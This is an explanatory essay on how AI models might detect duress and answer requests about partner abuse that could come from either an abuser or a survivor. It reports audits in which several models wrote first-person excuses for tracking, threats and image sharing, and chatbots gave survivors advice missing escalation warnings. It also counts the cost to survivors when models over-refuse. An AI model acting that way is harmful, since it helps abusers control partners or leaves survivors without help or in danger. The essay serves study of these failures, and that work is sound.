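Duress is probably rare among all the conversations an assistant has, so most of the flags from even a seemingly accurate detector could be wrong. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations take place under duress. A detector catches 80% of these, or 800, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,000, or 49,950. Only 800 of its 50,750 flags, about 1.6%, are correct.

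The general formula is

$$P(\text{duress} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s \cdot b}{s \cdot b + f \cdot (1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of conversations under duress, $s$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of all other conversations that it wrongly flags. If $f$ falls from 5% to 0.1%, the detector makes 999 false flags instead of 49,950, and about 44% of its flags are right.

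The same detector would perform respectably in a clinic. HARK, a set of four screening questions about partner violence (humiliation, afraid, rape, kick), also identifies 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of other women. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that makes recommendations to American clinicians, gives these figures in *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025). It uses 15% as a realistic share of women in primary care who have experienced partner violence. At that rate, HARK would flag 12,000 of every 100,000 women correctly and 4,250 wrongly, so about 74% of its flags would be right.

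| Setting | Share affected | Cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARK in US primary care | 15% | 80% | 5% | 74% |
| Assistant (invented) | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Assistant, far fewer false alarms (invented) | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 0.1% | 44% |
| The same, with duress rarer (invented) | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.1% | 7% |

Nobody knows what share of conversations happen under duress, so the last two rows could be far off. But no detector described so far has come near a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Almehmadi's detector wrongly flagged 10% of a very small sample. At that rate, if duress occurred in 1 in 1,000 conversations, only about 1% of the conversations flagged would involve duress, even if the detector caught every case.

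False alarms also build up for each user. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations at random, someone who starts 1,000 conversations a year has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

The value of a flag that is right 1.6% of the time depends on what the company does with it. The risk of duress is still 16 times as high as before the flag, which might justify mentioning that other people will see a change to a setting. The flag could not justify locking the account or calling the police, since more than 98 of every 100 flags would be wrong.

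### Obstacles that a better model would still face

Someone who controls a user can also dictate what the user types. A man who wants his partner to ask how to restore location sharing has no reason to let her sound upset. If it became known that an assistant looks for signs of fear, coercers could leave them out, and the detector would work worst against the most careful of them. An assistant that sees only text has less evidence than a bank, which can examine the payment as well as the words when it tries to spot a customer being coached by a fraudster.

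Sounding frightened isn't good evidence of duress either. People who write to assistants about biopsies, debts or exams may be frightened too, and a woman who left an abusive husband years ago may still be terrified when she writes about him. If one ordinary conversation in twenty sounds frightened, a detector that flags frightened text will already have the 5% false-alarm rate in the example.

Short messages make this worse. In the invented example, a flag is 16 times as likely in a conversation under duress as in any other (80% against 5%). To raise the probability of duress from 1 in 1,000 to an even chance, a detector would need evidence that is about 1,000 times as likely under duress. A user's statement that her husband is forcing her to type may well be that strong. The question "How do I turn location sharing back on?" seems unlikely to be, however capable the model is. A longer conversation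 helps if the user talks about her life, but not if she only asks more questions about phone settings.

Language and culture also change how often a model goes wrong. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the five models that sometimes wrote the apology declined in 70% of English replies, 36% in Hindi and 20% in Chinese. DeepSeek's model fell from 84% in English to 2% in Chinese. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the pattern, because the models declined more often in Catalan than in Spanish. Results in one language are therefore a poor guide to results in another, so a company would have to test each language.

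These differences are in how models respond to abuse, not in how well they detect duress, but a duress detector could easily have the same weakness. The researchers used one standard variety of each language, so their results don't cover dialects, but they cite audits that found worse service for speakers of minoritised dialects. A detector that looks for changes in a user's style might also mistake a woman who switches between two languages, or starts using a translation tool, for someone taking dictation.

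Developers can also rarely tell whether a model was right to suspect duress. Researchers who test screening questions in clinics compare the answers with a longer questionnaire, often one with 39 questions, but developers have no such check. A user may close the app whether the suspicion was right or wrong. Ratings could mislead developers, since a coerced woman might give a thumbs-up to whatever answer satisfied the man beside her.

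Researchers could get better data by asking survivors who are no longer being controlled to mark the messages in their old chats that someone else ordered them to send. The survivors would need to give informed consent, and the sample would miss everyone who hasn't got out, but the text would be real. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

### Whether an assistant can simply ask

Doctors can ask patients about partner violence instead of having to infer it from how they describe a headache. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends that clinicians screen women of reproductive age for it, partly because many people don't disclose abuse unless asked directly.

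The questions vary in how well they detect abuse. *Screening for Intimate Partner Violence and for Caregiver Abuse* (Feltner, Peat and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence behind the recommendation, found that nine tools for detecting violence in the past year caught between 26% and 87% of cases. Shorter screening can miss more cases. *Single Question vs Ongoing Violence Assessment Tool for Intimate Partner Violence Screening* tested a single question in an emergency department, about whether anyone had hit, kicked, punched or otherwise hurt the patient in the past year. It missed about half the cases that a longer questionnaire found. The question also doesn't cover a partner who controls the patient without hitting them.

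Some evidence suggests that a machine could ask these questions well. *Effectiveness of ICT-based intimate partner violence interventions*, a review, describes a study in which 250 women answered both a health professional and a computer, and 27% disclosed partner violence in person compared with 34% on the computer. *Electronic Health Record–Based Screening for Intimate Partner Violence* reports a trial of a primary care screening system in which confidential questions on the examination-room computer identified many more patients at possible risk.

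*Tools for the identification of victims of domestic abuse and modern slavery* (Tomsett, Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) found the same tendency across a wider set of studies. In 11 of 18 evaluations, remote or computerised screening did at least as well as face-to-face screening. Some participants said that a computer wouldn't judge them. Two studies, one with low-income African-American women and one in Portugal, found the opposite preference.

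Disclosure doesn't necessarily lead to help, though. Feltner and colleagues found three randomised trials, with 3,759 women, that compared screening with no screening. None showed a significant reduction in violence. In the largest, women answered three questions on a computer, and those who said yes to any of them saw a short video encouraging them to seek help and got a printed list of local services. An assistant that asks about safety and then gives a helpline number would be doing something very similar.

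The Task Force recommends screening anyway because some longer programmes did reduce violence, including repeated home visits during and after pregnancy. An assistant can't provide these programmes. The trials measured violence over 3 to 18 months, so they don't rule out that some women valued the list or used it later.

All this evidence depends heavily on privacy. Sohal, Eldridge and Feder (2007) tested HARK in *The sensitivity and specificity of four questions (HARK)* by approaching women in doctors' waiting rooms in east London, excluding anyone who was with another adult or a child over four. HARK's 80% therefore comes from women whom researchers could question alone. Two of the three screening trials also enrolled only women whom staff could separate from their companions. Two trials looked for harm from screening and found none, but that is little evidence that a question is safe when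 it appears on a phone a partner is holding.

Clinicians who work by phone or video already face this problem. A social worker in *Sociotechnical Challenges in Implementing Domestic Violence Screening via Telehealth and In-Person Care* can ask a companion to leave the room during an in-person appointment, but said that on a video call, "we don't always know if the patient even has privacy". The patient may say she has privacy while someone listens from the next room. Providers in *Provider perspectives on telehealth for contraceptive care* thought that screening could be counterproductive and put the patient at risk if a partner was listening.

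Clinicians can also fail to detect duress in person. *A Clinical Decision Support Tool for Intimate Partner Violence Screening* describes software that prompts doctors to ask women veterans about partner violence, and states that it has no solution for a partner who refuses to leave the room. If the doctor asks in front of him, the woman may hide the abuse, or she may disclose it and face retaliation that endangers her life.

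If a user can't answer in private, asking about duress is risky, and a "no" is very weak evidence that the user is safe. Suppose again that 1 in 1,000 users is under duress, and that the assistant's question is as accurate as HARK. If users can answer in private, a "no" lowers the probability of duress to about 1 in 4,700. If they can't, and only 10% of coerced users dare to say yes, a "no" lowers it only to about 1 in 1,060. The 10% is a guess, but any low figure gives much the same result.

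Asking users whether they are safe can also do harm, however they answer. Unlike a doctor's spoken question, "Are you safe at home?" stays on the screen and in the chat history, where a partner can find it and demand to know what the user said to prompt it. Asking "Are you alone?" first doesn't solve this, because the partner can read that question too, or type "yes" while posing as the user.

Assistants can't copy a solution from telehealth, which hasn't solved this problem either. Tomsett and colleagues searched for studies from 2000 to 2023 and found no validated tool for clinicians to use in remote consultations. For modern slavery, which includes forced labour, they found no remote screening tools at all.

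Asking whether a user is being watched is easier to justify once she has mentioned the danger herself. A question such as "Does he read this phone?" then reveals less, because the subject is already in the conversation. But anyone monitoring the phone could still read the question, and someone else may answer it.

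## Requests that could come from an abuser or a survivor

An assistant that can't tell who is typing, and can't safely ask, has to give much the same reply to everyone who sends the same words. Choosing that reply is hardest for dual-use requests, where the answer could help a survivor protect herself or help an abuser control someone.

### What abusers want from an assistant

There is little research on this. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, searched more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 about chatbots and violence against women and girls. Half were about a single companion app, Replika, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier. The researchers call abuse "chatbot-enabled" when a chatbot helps its user harm someone, for example with detailed guidance on stalking or harassment. They think this is more dangerous than older technology-facilitated abuse because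 a chatbot can fit its advice to one victim. That seems right for some requests, such as those about tracking a phone, where an assistant can ask which model the victim has and a web page can't. But 12 studies, most of them about something else, can't show how often abusers use assistants this way.

In *Chapter One*, an essay she posted online, the survivor jessmaeve writes that her partner of 23 years made her give friends and family a phone number that recorded and transcribed every call. He pasted the transcripts into ChatGPT and asked for "tone analysis". He also built a custom model to go through her journals, poems and essays. The output was sometimes admiring and sometimes damning, and he treated it as the truth about her. Pauses counted as evasion and wrong dates as proof against her. She says police and lawyers often dismissed AI's role.

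This is one person's account, so it can't show how common such behaviour is, but it shows how ordinary the requests can look. He already had her words and asked a chatbot what they meant. A survivor might do the same with her husband's messages to check whether she is right to find them frightening.

Abusers may also want help making excuses. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) draws on decades of research into the excuses violent men make. A man may deny that he was responsible or that he hurt the woman, say that she deserved it, attack whoever criticises him, or claim that he acted out of love. Instead of having to think of these excuses himself, he can now get a fluent version from an assistant in seconds, and another if she isn't persuaded.

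A request to monitor someone can sound like care. A man may write that his wife has been ill and he worries when she is out, or that he wants to see what the children do on the family tablet. Either may be true, but if his wife also uses the tablet for her messages, a setting that shows him the children's activity may show him hers. Parents who want to protect a child seldom need to hide the monitoring from the other parent, so a request to hide it from his wife is much more worrying than a request to monitor the tablet.

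An abuser who expects a refusal can also pose as the survivor. If he writes that someone is tracking him and asks where the tracker might be, he will learn from the answer where his partner is likely to search.

### How six models responded to abusers' requests

Lyu and colleagues at the University of Barcelona tested how readily models write an abuser's excuses for him. On 21 December 2025 they sent each of six models 1,600 requests for a short first-person message justifying abuse. The requests covered 320 fictional scenarios, each worded in five ways. The scenarios combined five kinds of relationship with four kinds of abuse (sharing intimate images, tracking, repeated sexual messages, and threats). They also varied in whether the woman had ever consented and how she had resisted, from going silent to blocking the man and consulting a lawyer.

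They counted a reply as a non-refusal if it supplied the message, with or without a warning attached.

| Model | Refused | Wrote it with a warning | Wrote it without a warning | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 2512 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 3 | 3 | 1,594 | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 6 | 5 | 1,589 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 13 | 1,573 | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1,458 | 68 | 74 | 91.1% |
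| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,546 | 43 | 11 | 96.6% |

ChatGPT had 142 non-refusals (8.9%) and Claude had 54 (3.4%), including replies with warnings. Counting those replies makes sense because the man can delete the warning and send the rest. Without them, the rates fall to 4.6% for ChatGPT and 0.7% for Claude.

People labelled 240 replies to train and test a classifier, which then labelled about 85% of the replies. People checked the other 15%. Two coders then reread all 196 non-refusals from ChatGPT and Claude and agreed on every one. They did not reread all 3,004 refusals, so the true number of non-refusals could be a little higher.

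ChatGPT and Claude were much more likely to write the message when the woman was the man's current partner. The table gives non-refusals out of 320 requests for each relationship.

| Relationship to the woman | ChatGPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Married or living together | 49 (15.3%) | 30 (9.4%) |
| Long-term partner | 61 (19.1%) | 13 (4.1%) |
| Former partner | 7 (2.2%) | 7 (2.2%) |
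| Dating, or he is pursuing her | 14 (4.4%) | 3 (0.9%) |
| Stranger | 11 (3.4%) | 1 (0.3%) |

Of Claude's 54 failures, 37 were about tracking, including all 11 messages it wrote without a warning. ChatGPT's failures were more spread out, with 48 about tracking, 49 about sexual messages, 35 about threats and 10 about intimate images.

A woman's resistance should make a model more careful, and with Claude it mostly did. Claude wrote 29 of 400 messages when she had only gone quiet, and one of 400 when she had blocked the man or taken similar action. ChatGPT wrote 82 messages when she had gone quiet, 15 when she had said she was uncomfortable and 9 when she had clearly told him to stop, but 36 when she had blocked him, reported him or seen a lawyer. Thirty-three of those 36 concerned a wife or long-term partner. The rise from 9 to 36 is troubling because a woman who has just seen a lawyer may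 be about to leave, which is often the most dangerous time. Lyu and colleagues instead stress the overall fall from 82 to 36.

To isolate the effect of the relationship, the researchers made 300 pairs of requests that differed only in the words describing the woman. One version used "my wife" or one of three similar terms, and the other used "a stranger" or one of three similar terms. ChatGPT wrote 4.4 times as many messages about the partner as about the stranger, and Claude wrote 10.8 times as many. The other four models wrote almost all the messages in both versions, so the comparison can't measure how the relationship affected their responses.

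When choosing the pairs, the researchers oversampled scenarios in which a model had already written a message, because a pair that a model refuses twice can't show whether the label has an effect. The two ratios therefore don't measure how often the models fail overall, but the full set of 1,600 requests suggests that the oversampling didn't inflate them. In that set, ChatGPT's non-refusal rate for current partners was 5 times its rate for strangers, and Claude's was about 21 times as high, although Claude's figure depends on a single message about a stranger.

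The difference between the two labels doesn't justify the gap here, because every scenario already showed that the woman was at least uncomfortable with what the man was doing. Treating the labels differently could be reasonable in everyday requests, since most people who ask where their wife is are not stalking her, while someone who asks where a stranger is probably has no legitimate reason to know.

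Lyu and colleagues then put a preamble of 60–80 words before each of the 320 scenarios. The preamble cited the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women and stated that a reply supporting digital abuse would count as harmful. With the preamble, the six models refused 1,918 of 1,920 requests. Mistral's model went from refusing none to refusing all 320. So the models that had complied could refuse, but usually didn't unless prompted to look for abuse.

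The researchers suggest that companies build such a preamble into their products for narrow categories of high-risk request, but they tested it only on harmful requests. A model that refuses everything would also score 100%, so the test doesn't show whether the preamble would make a model refuse a survivor who wants help understanding a threatening text. A company would also have to detect which conversations belong in the high-risk category, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

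Correcting a model worked only within the same conversation. When the researchers explained why a message was harmful, every model agreed. But when they sent the original requests again in new conversations that day, Claude wrote 52 of its 54 messages again and ChatGPT wrote 137 of its 142. A week later, the figures were 54 and 140. This is expected, since a correction in one chat doesn't retrain the model. The results also show that these failures were repeatable, so a man who finds a request that works can probably reuse it.

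The audit has several limits. A fictional message that excuses tracking is less dangerous than instructions for tracking someone, and models may handle the two differently. The requests were in English, and the researchers didn't test longer conversations in which a user gradually steers the model. They also used the API, which software developers use to reach a model, without developer instructions. The consumer apps add instructions and other safeguards, so their refusal rates could differ.

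The tested models are also old. OpenAI, for example, had moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 by July 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In the same team's other study, GPT-5.5 never wrote the apology letter, which is encouraging. But that request came from the woman rather than the man, so the result can't show whether the gap between "wife" and "stranger" has closed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

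OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave, but neither claims that its models always follow them. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully follow its rules, and that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. The model should refuse if the user reveals an illegal purpose, even if it would give the same information to someone else, because helping would amount to endorsing the plan. But it should never ask users what they intend in order to decide whether to refuse. This rule is sensible for partner abuse, since asking would achieve little.

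OpenAI admits that some harmful users will get help under these rules. For example, a model should refuse to help someone get away with shoplifting but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as a shop owner. OpenAI regards what the thief then does as human misuse and may act against his account. McGlynn and colleagues criticise this reasoning at two other companies, xAI and Character.AI, which they say hold users responsible for harm that the chatbot could have prevented by refusing. The disagreement is partly about blame. An abuser is responsible for how he misuses an answer, but holding him responsible doesn't make his partner safer, so a company still has to decide whether the answer is worth giving.

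When information can both help and harm, OpenAI wants its models to give neutral facts without detailed instructions. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI's document on violence in general, describes the same approach. It adds that some risks become visible only over a long conversation or several conversations. A question about trackers is more worrying after a user has spent an hour accusing his wife of an affair.

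OpenAI's privacy rule forbids the model from giving out private information about people, such as a mayor's personal phone number or the home addresses of a company's staff. But when users supply the material themselves, the model may translate, summarise or analyse it, and should assume that they had the right to share it. The partner in jessmaeve's account supplied the call transcripts himself, so this rule would not have protected her. A stricter rule, though, would also stop a survivor from getting help with the threats on her own phone. It may be better to limit what the model concludes from the material. The model can point out a threat in a message because the threat is there in the text, but whoever asks, it can't tell from a transcript whether an absent woman is lying.

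OpenAI is more wary of impersonation in its rules on politics. If a user describes himself and asks the model to change his vote, the model should give general arguments rather than ones tailored to him. Otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the target. The same reasoning applies to an abuser who poses as a survivor. A model can treat a user's account of being tracked as true and still leave out details that would be dangerous if it were false.

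These rules come from the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, which OpenAI has since updated in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's list of changes is mostly about teenagers and doesn't include intent or privacy. The August update also clarifies how a model should handle unsupported premises, which could matter when a man asks for help with his "narcissistic" wife and the only evidence is his own description.

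Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) comes closer to a general method. Since Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response across all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, would use the answer to hurt people. It can answer others even if most senders mean harm, because the harm would be small or the benefit to the rest large.

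Claude can help more when a user gives a believable reason, though it should remember that people invent reasons. It can also refuse help it would otherwise give when a user shows clear ill intent. Anthropic includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude has to weigh.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches often lead to the same reply. Under either, the assistant would explain how to check a phone for trackers, and would refuse to help a man secretly read his wife's messages if he says he wants to catch her out. The approaches could differ on a request that is worrying but reveals no intent. OpenAI starts by assuming the user means well and then limits the detail, while Anthropic starts by considering the range of people who might be asking.

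### Choosing one reply for every sender

Anthropic's method can be turned into a simple formula. Suppose a share $p$ of the people who send a message are abusers. An answer gives each of the other senders a benefit $b$, on average, and lets each abuser do harm $h$. Answering does more good than refusing when

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,h, \quad\text{which means}\quad p < \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

If answering an abuser does as much harm as answering a survivor does good, the assistant should answer as long as fewer than half the senders are abusers. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the limit is 10%. If one sender in a thousand is an abuser, refusing makes sense only if the harm is more than 999 times the benefit.

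$b$ and $h$ measure only the benefit and harm that the assistant's answer adds. An answer adds little harm if an abuser could find the same instructions with one web search, but it may greatly help a survivor who has ten minutes alone and doesn't know what to search for.

Suppose a user asks how to find trackers on her own phone. Among the people who ask this and aren't abusers, let one in twenty be a survivor, who gains 100 units from an answer, and let the rest gain 5 units of reassurance. The average benefit is then about 10. An abuser who asks can learn which checks his partner might run, so let the harm be 5. Answering then does more good than harm if fewer than 10/15, or 67%, of the people asking are abusers. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Even if the harm were 30, answering would be right unless at least a quarter of the people asking were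 abusers, which seems very unlikely for a question about one's own phone.

Some people who ask how to secretly read another adult's messages have a serious reason, such as a woman who fears that her husband is planning to hurt her. But instructions could put her in more danger if he noticed, and most other people who ask would gain little that they have a right to. If the average benefit is 1 and the harm from helping an abuser is 50, helping does more harm than good once abusers make up more than about 2% of those asking. Their share is surely higher, because secretly reading a partner's messages is itself a common form of control.

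The assistant can offer partial help instead of full instructions or a refusal. When asked about trackers, it could explain how to check for them and warn that finding nothing proves little, without naming the products that the checks miss. When asked about monitoring messages, it could explain that secret monitoring is often illegal, describe child accounts that the child knows about, and show users how to find out whether someone else is reading their messages.

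| Request | Answer | Benefit $b$ | Harm $h$ | Better than refusing if the abusers' share is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find trackers on one's own phone | Full | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Find trackers on one's own phone | Partial | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Read another adult's messages | Full | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Read another adult's messages | Partial | 0.8 | 1 | 44% |

A partial answer has a higher limit in both cases, but that doesn't make it the best choice. It has to beat the full answer as well as a refusal. If the partial answer has benefit $b'$ and harm $h'$, it beats the full one when

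$$p > \frac{b-b'}{(b-b')+(h-h')}.$$

For trackers this comes to 20%. If only 5% of the people asking are abusers, leaving out the details hurts survivors more than it hinders abusers, so the assistant should give the full answer. For messages the figure is about 0.4%, so the partial answer is best when the abusers' share is between 0.4% and 44%. Above 44%, the assistant should refuse, at least on these numbers.

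Nobody has measured $p$ for any of these questions, and it depends on the product and the wording. People who ask about monitoring in a parental-control app are more likely to be parents, and people who ask on a shelter's website are more likely to be survivors. Adding "without her knowing" to a question about a partner's phone sharply raises the share of askers who are abusers.

A user's claim to be a survivor should lower the estimated chance that they are an abuser, but only if abusers make that claim less often than other people who ask the same question. Suppose 10% of the people who ask a question are abusers, and an abuser is a third as likely as anyone else to say that a partner is tracking them. Abusers then make up about 3.6% of the people who say this. If abusers learn that saying it gets better answers and start saying it as often as everyone else, their share returns to 10% and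 the claim is no longer evidence. The assistant can still take the claim seriously in its tone and advice, but shouldn't rely on it to justify giving an answer that would be very harmful if an abuser got it.

The formula gives equal weight to harm to the user's partner and benefit to the user. Some people would give the harm more weight, because the partner isn't in the conversation and can't object. They can do this by raising $h$. Tripling the weight lowers the limit for the full answer about trackers from 67% to 40%, and the assistant should still give that answer.

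### When refusing fails and answering backfires

Refusing these requests leaves survivors without help, and audits of harmful requests don't measure that loss. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to find a tracker on their phone, and 100 of them are abusers. With the numbers above, refusing everyone prevents 500 units of harm and withholds 9,000 units of benefit. A company that measures how often its model refuses harmful requests should therefore also test matching requests from survivors, such as a woman who pastes in her husband's excuses for tracking her and asks what to make of them. If the model refuses both the man's request and hers, it has learned to avoid the subject of abuse more than to recognise it.

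Survivors also don't always say that they are trying to protect themselves. A woman who wants to know how her husband reads her messages may ask how someone can read another person's messages. If the assistant treats this as a request to spy, she learns nothing. A partial answer that explains how to check her own accounts gives her what she needs without requiring her to explain herself.

An abuser can learn from defensive advice. He can use a list of places to look for a tracker to choose a different hiding place, and instructions for removing a partner's access to anticipate what his partner may do next. How much this helps him depends on what he already knew. If he set up her phone and has her password, he gains little from hearing that she should review the list of signed-in devices. He would gain much more from knowing which spying apps a particular scan misses. She could act safely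 without that information, as long as the assistant tells her that the scan can miss things.

Leaving out detail also has risks. A survivor who finds no tracker on her phone may feel safe even though the abuser is tracking her through a shared account. An answer that is vague about how tracking works could leave her worse off than no answer, in which case $b'$ would be negative. The safest details to cut are those about hiding a tracker or getting around a defence, since survivors rarely need them.

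Blocked users can also switch to a more permissive model. Four of the six models in the Barcelona audit refused fewer than 1% of the requests, and Lyu and colleagues argue that the most permissive popular model determines the actual level of safety for everybody. OpenAI says it may close a banned user's other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones, but it can't stop him from using other companies' models.

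Switching weakens the case for refusing without destroying it. Let $q$ be the share of refused abusers who get the same answer elsewhere, and $r$ the share of other refused users who do. A refusal then prevents only $(1-q)h$ of harm per abuser, but it also costs each of the other users only $(1-r)b$. The limit becomes

$$p < \frac{(1-r)\,b}{(1-r)\,b+(1-q)\,h}.$$

If abusers and other users switch assistants equally often, the limit doesn't change. But abusers may well switch more, since a man who wants to read his wife's messages can spend all evening trying different assistants, while she may have only a few minutes before he comes home. Suppose 80% of abusers find the answer elsewhere and only 20% of other users do. The limit for full instructions on reading another adult's messages then rises from about 2% to about 7%. The assistant should still refuse, because abusers probably make up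 well over 7% of the people who ask.

For the question about trackers, the same assumptions raise the limit from 67% to 89%. If an assistant refused, most of the survivors would get no help, while most of the abusers would turn to another model.

Lyu and colleagues would rather address switching between providers with a common minimum standard for all of them. That would help more than any one company's refusals, provided the standard also required companies to answer survivors. If it counted only refusals, companies could easily meet it by refusing everyone. Even a good standard would do little to restrict open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, though running one takes more technical skill than most abusers seem to use.

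## What makes advice safe for someone who may be watched

Even when an assistant is right to help a survivor, its advice can put her in danger. Most security advice is written for attacks by strangers, who move on when they lose access. An abusive partner knows whose account has locked him out, and he may soon be home to retaliate.

Suppose a woman asks how to keep her husband out of her email. The standard answer is to change the password and sign out every other device. This works, but he finds out the next time he tries to read her messages. He may demand the new password, or conclude that she is about to leave.

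*Digital Safety from Domestic Violence* (2024), a leaflet from the American phone company AT&T, warns that deleting stalkerware, or hidden monitoring apps, could send a notification to whoever installed it. The app may also be the user's best evidence of what that person did. *Stalkerware*, from the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), an American organisation that publishes technology advice for survivors, tells them to think about safety before they even look for such an app, because some abusers escalate when it disappears.

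A user who replaces a monitored phone can easily carry the monitoring over to her new one. NNEDV's *Survivors Guide to Phones* (2021) advises against connecting the new phone to old Google or iCloud accounts, or moving data from a backup or SIM card, because this could reinstall stalkerware. It suggests that she may want to keep the monitored phone as evidence, but warns that the phone can reveal her location when she turns it back on.

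| Common advice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Change the password | He loses access and notices. |
| Delete the monitoring app | His feed stops, and she loses evidence. |
| Reset the phone | She loses evidence, and a backup can bring the app back. |
| Buy a new phone | He may see it or find it on the bill. Her old accounts may still show him where she is. |
| Block his number | He notices, and she stops receiving threats that she could have shown to the police. |
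| Destroy a GPS tracker | He learns that she has found it, and she loses evidence. |

She may still need to end his access, since he can go on reading her messages for as long as he has it. A woman who has moved to a secret address may need to do this today, but for a woman who still lives with him, it might be safe only once she has somewhere to go.

### How four chatbots answered survivors' questions

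*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether chatbots take these risks into account. The researchers, from New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, collected 1,183 questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora. They narrowed these to 385 relevant ones and chose 193 that covered 17 types of abuse and 28 means of carrying it out, from spyware to shared phone plans. Survivors asked 139 of these questions, and the other 54 might have come from abusers.

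The researchers put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots built for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Ruth is built on Claude and comes from the Parasol Cooperative. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. Aimee is built on GPT. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, it is the main feature of Aimee Says, an abuse awareness platform that Anne Wintemute cofounded.

Two researchers then compared the replies with guidance from organisations such as NNEDV. They rated GPT-4o's replies to all 193 questions. For each of the other three chatbots, they stopped after 49 replies because they were finding no new kinds of error. Six of each 49 were replies to questions that might have come from abusers. In total, they rated 268 replies to survivors' questions, just over half of them from GPT-4o.

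They rated 86% of the 268 replies imperfect, meaning inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. The share they rated unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. Inaccuracies were most common in Ruth's replies (62%) and least common in GPT-4o's (44%).

The paper's introduction also reports that 81% of responses were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and that 60% left out critical safety warnings. The 81% seems to exclude safety as a criterion, which would explain why it is lower than the 86%. The 60% looks like the share of unsafe responses across all four chatbots, since it falls between GPT-4o's 54% and Aimee's 74%.

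"Unsafe" here mostly means that a reply lacked a needed warning. These are the warnings the researchers most often found missing.

| Missing warning | Times missing |
|---|---|
| Avoid tipping off the abuser, so that you can collect evidence | 88 |
| Making changes could lead to escalation | 80 |
| Take care when acting on a phone with spyware or in view of a camera | 33 |
| Take care when setting up a new phone or phone account | 22 |
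| Take care when changing shared accounts and devices | 16 |
| Secure messaging apps may not help if he can open your phone | 13 |

One reply could lack several of these. GPT-4o accounts for 48 of the 80 missing warnings about escalation, but the researchers also read far more of its replies than other models' replies.

Some of the advice was wrong for the situation. The chatbots recommended a VPN 21 times against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment. A VPN hides a user's internet address from the sites she visits, but does nothing about spyware already on her phone. They suggested securing the Wi-Fi 19 times in cases where the abuser lived in the home or the problem was spyware. When a woman wrote that her ex had posted a pornographic video of her, they told her to change her passwords.

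The 86% is a harsh measure, though. The researchers marked replies as incomplete 47 times for not mentioning that a banking app can reveal whether someone has removed a phone's built-in protections. Such apps usually refuse to run on phones without those protections. The check is clever, but few survivors would need it in a first answer.

The accuracy ratings are also less certain than the rest. Before dividing up the work, both researchers rated the same 30 replies. They agreed well on completeness and safety, and both judged all 30 replies completely accurate. Yet they later found inaccuracies in at least 44% of each chatbot's replies. Either those 30 replies were unusually accurate or the researchers later applied a stricter standard.

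The prompts make it hard to compare the specialist chatbots with the general ones. The researchers told the general chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude, to act as an advocate who puts victims' safety first, because both had often neglected safety in early trials. A survivor who types her question without such a prompt might get a worse answer than the study suggests. The researchers told the specialist chatbots, Ruth and Aimee, that the user was safe and that the advice would not put her at risk. They also told Ruth that nobody could monitor the device. These prompts stopped the two chatbots from asking questions before they answered, but also gave them a reason to leave out warnings. Even so, Ruth did better on safety than Claude.

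All four chatbots sometimes helped with the questions that might have come from abusers, including a request for spyware that works on a recent iPhone. Aimee and Ruth answered two-thirds, presumably four of the six that the researchers rated for each, but six questions are too few to give a reliable rate. The researchers told GPT-4o and Claude that every question came from a victim of partner abuse, and told Ruth that all the questions concerned the user's own devices. The test therefore shows how the chatbots respond to an abuser who claims to be a survivor, rather than to one who asks openly.

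### What survivors thought of the advice

Prakash and colleagues also surveyed 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse. Each person read five replies and rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be. Most said they would feel at least somewhat confident. Average confidence was highest for Aimee's replies, at 2.35 out of 3, although the experts had rated more of Aimee's replies unsafe than any other chatbot's. It was lowest for Ruth's, at 1.98.

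Survivors were no more confident about the 22 replies the experts considered perfect than about the imperfect ones. With so few perfect replies, the survey could easily have missed a real difference, and the participants also disagreed a lot with each other. Still, a company shouldn't treat a survivor's approval as proof that advice is safe, because a missing warning is hard to notice.

Many participants thought about escalation, which came up 72 times in their comments. One, responding to the suggestion that she get her own phone plan, wrote that her spouse paid the bill and that the change "could lead to an argument as to WHY I want to do it".

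Another 71 comments described replies as overwhelming, and 41 of those were about Ruth. One of Ruth's replies was 692 words long. The researchers had asked Ruth for as much detail as possible, but they had asked the same of Aimee, which received only seven such complaints. Ruth also opened every reply with a standard introduction that included a request for donations.

### Newer tests

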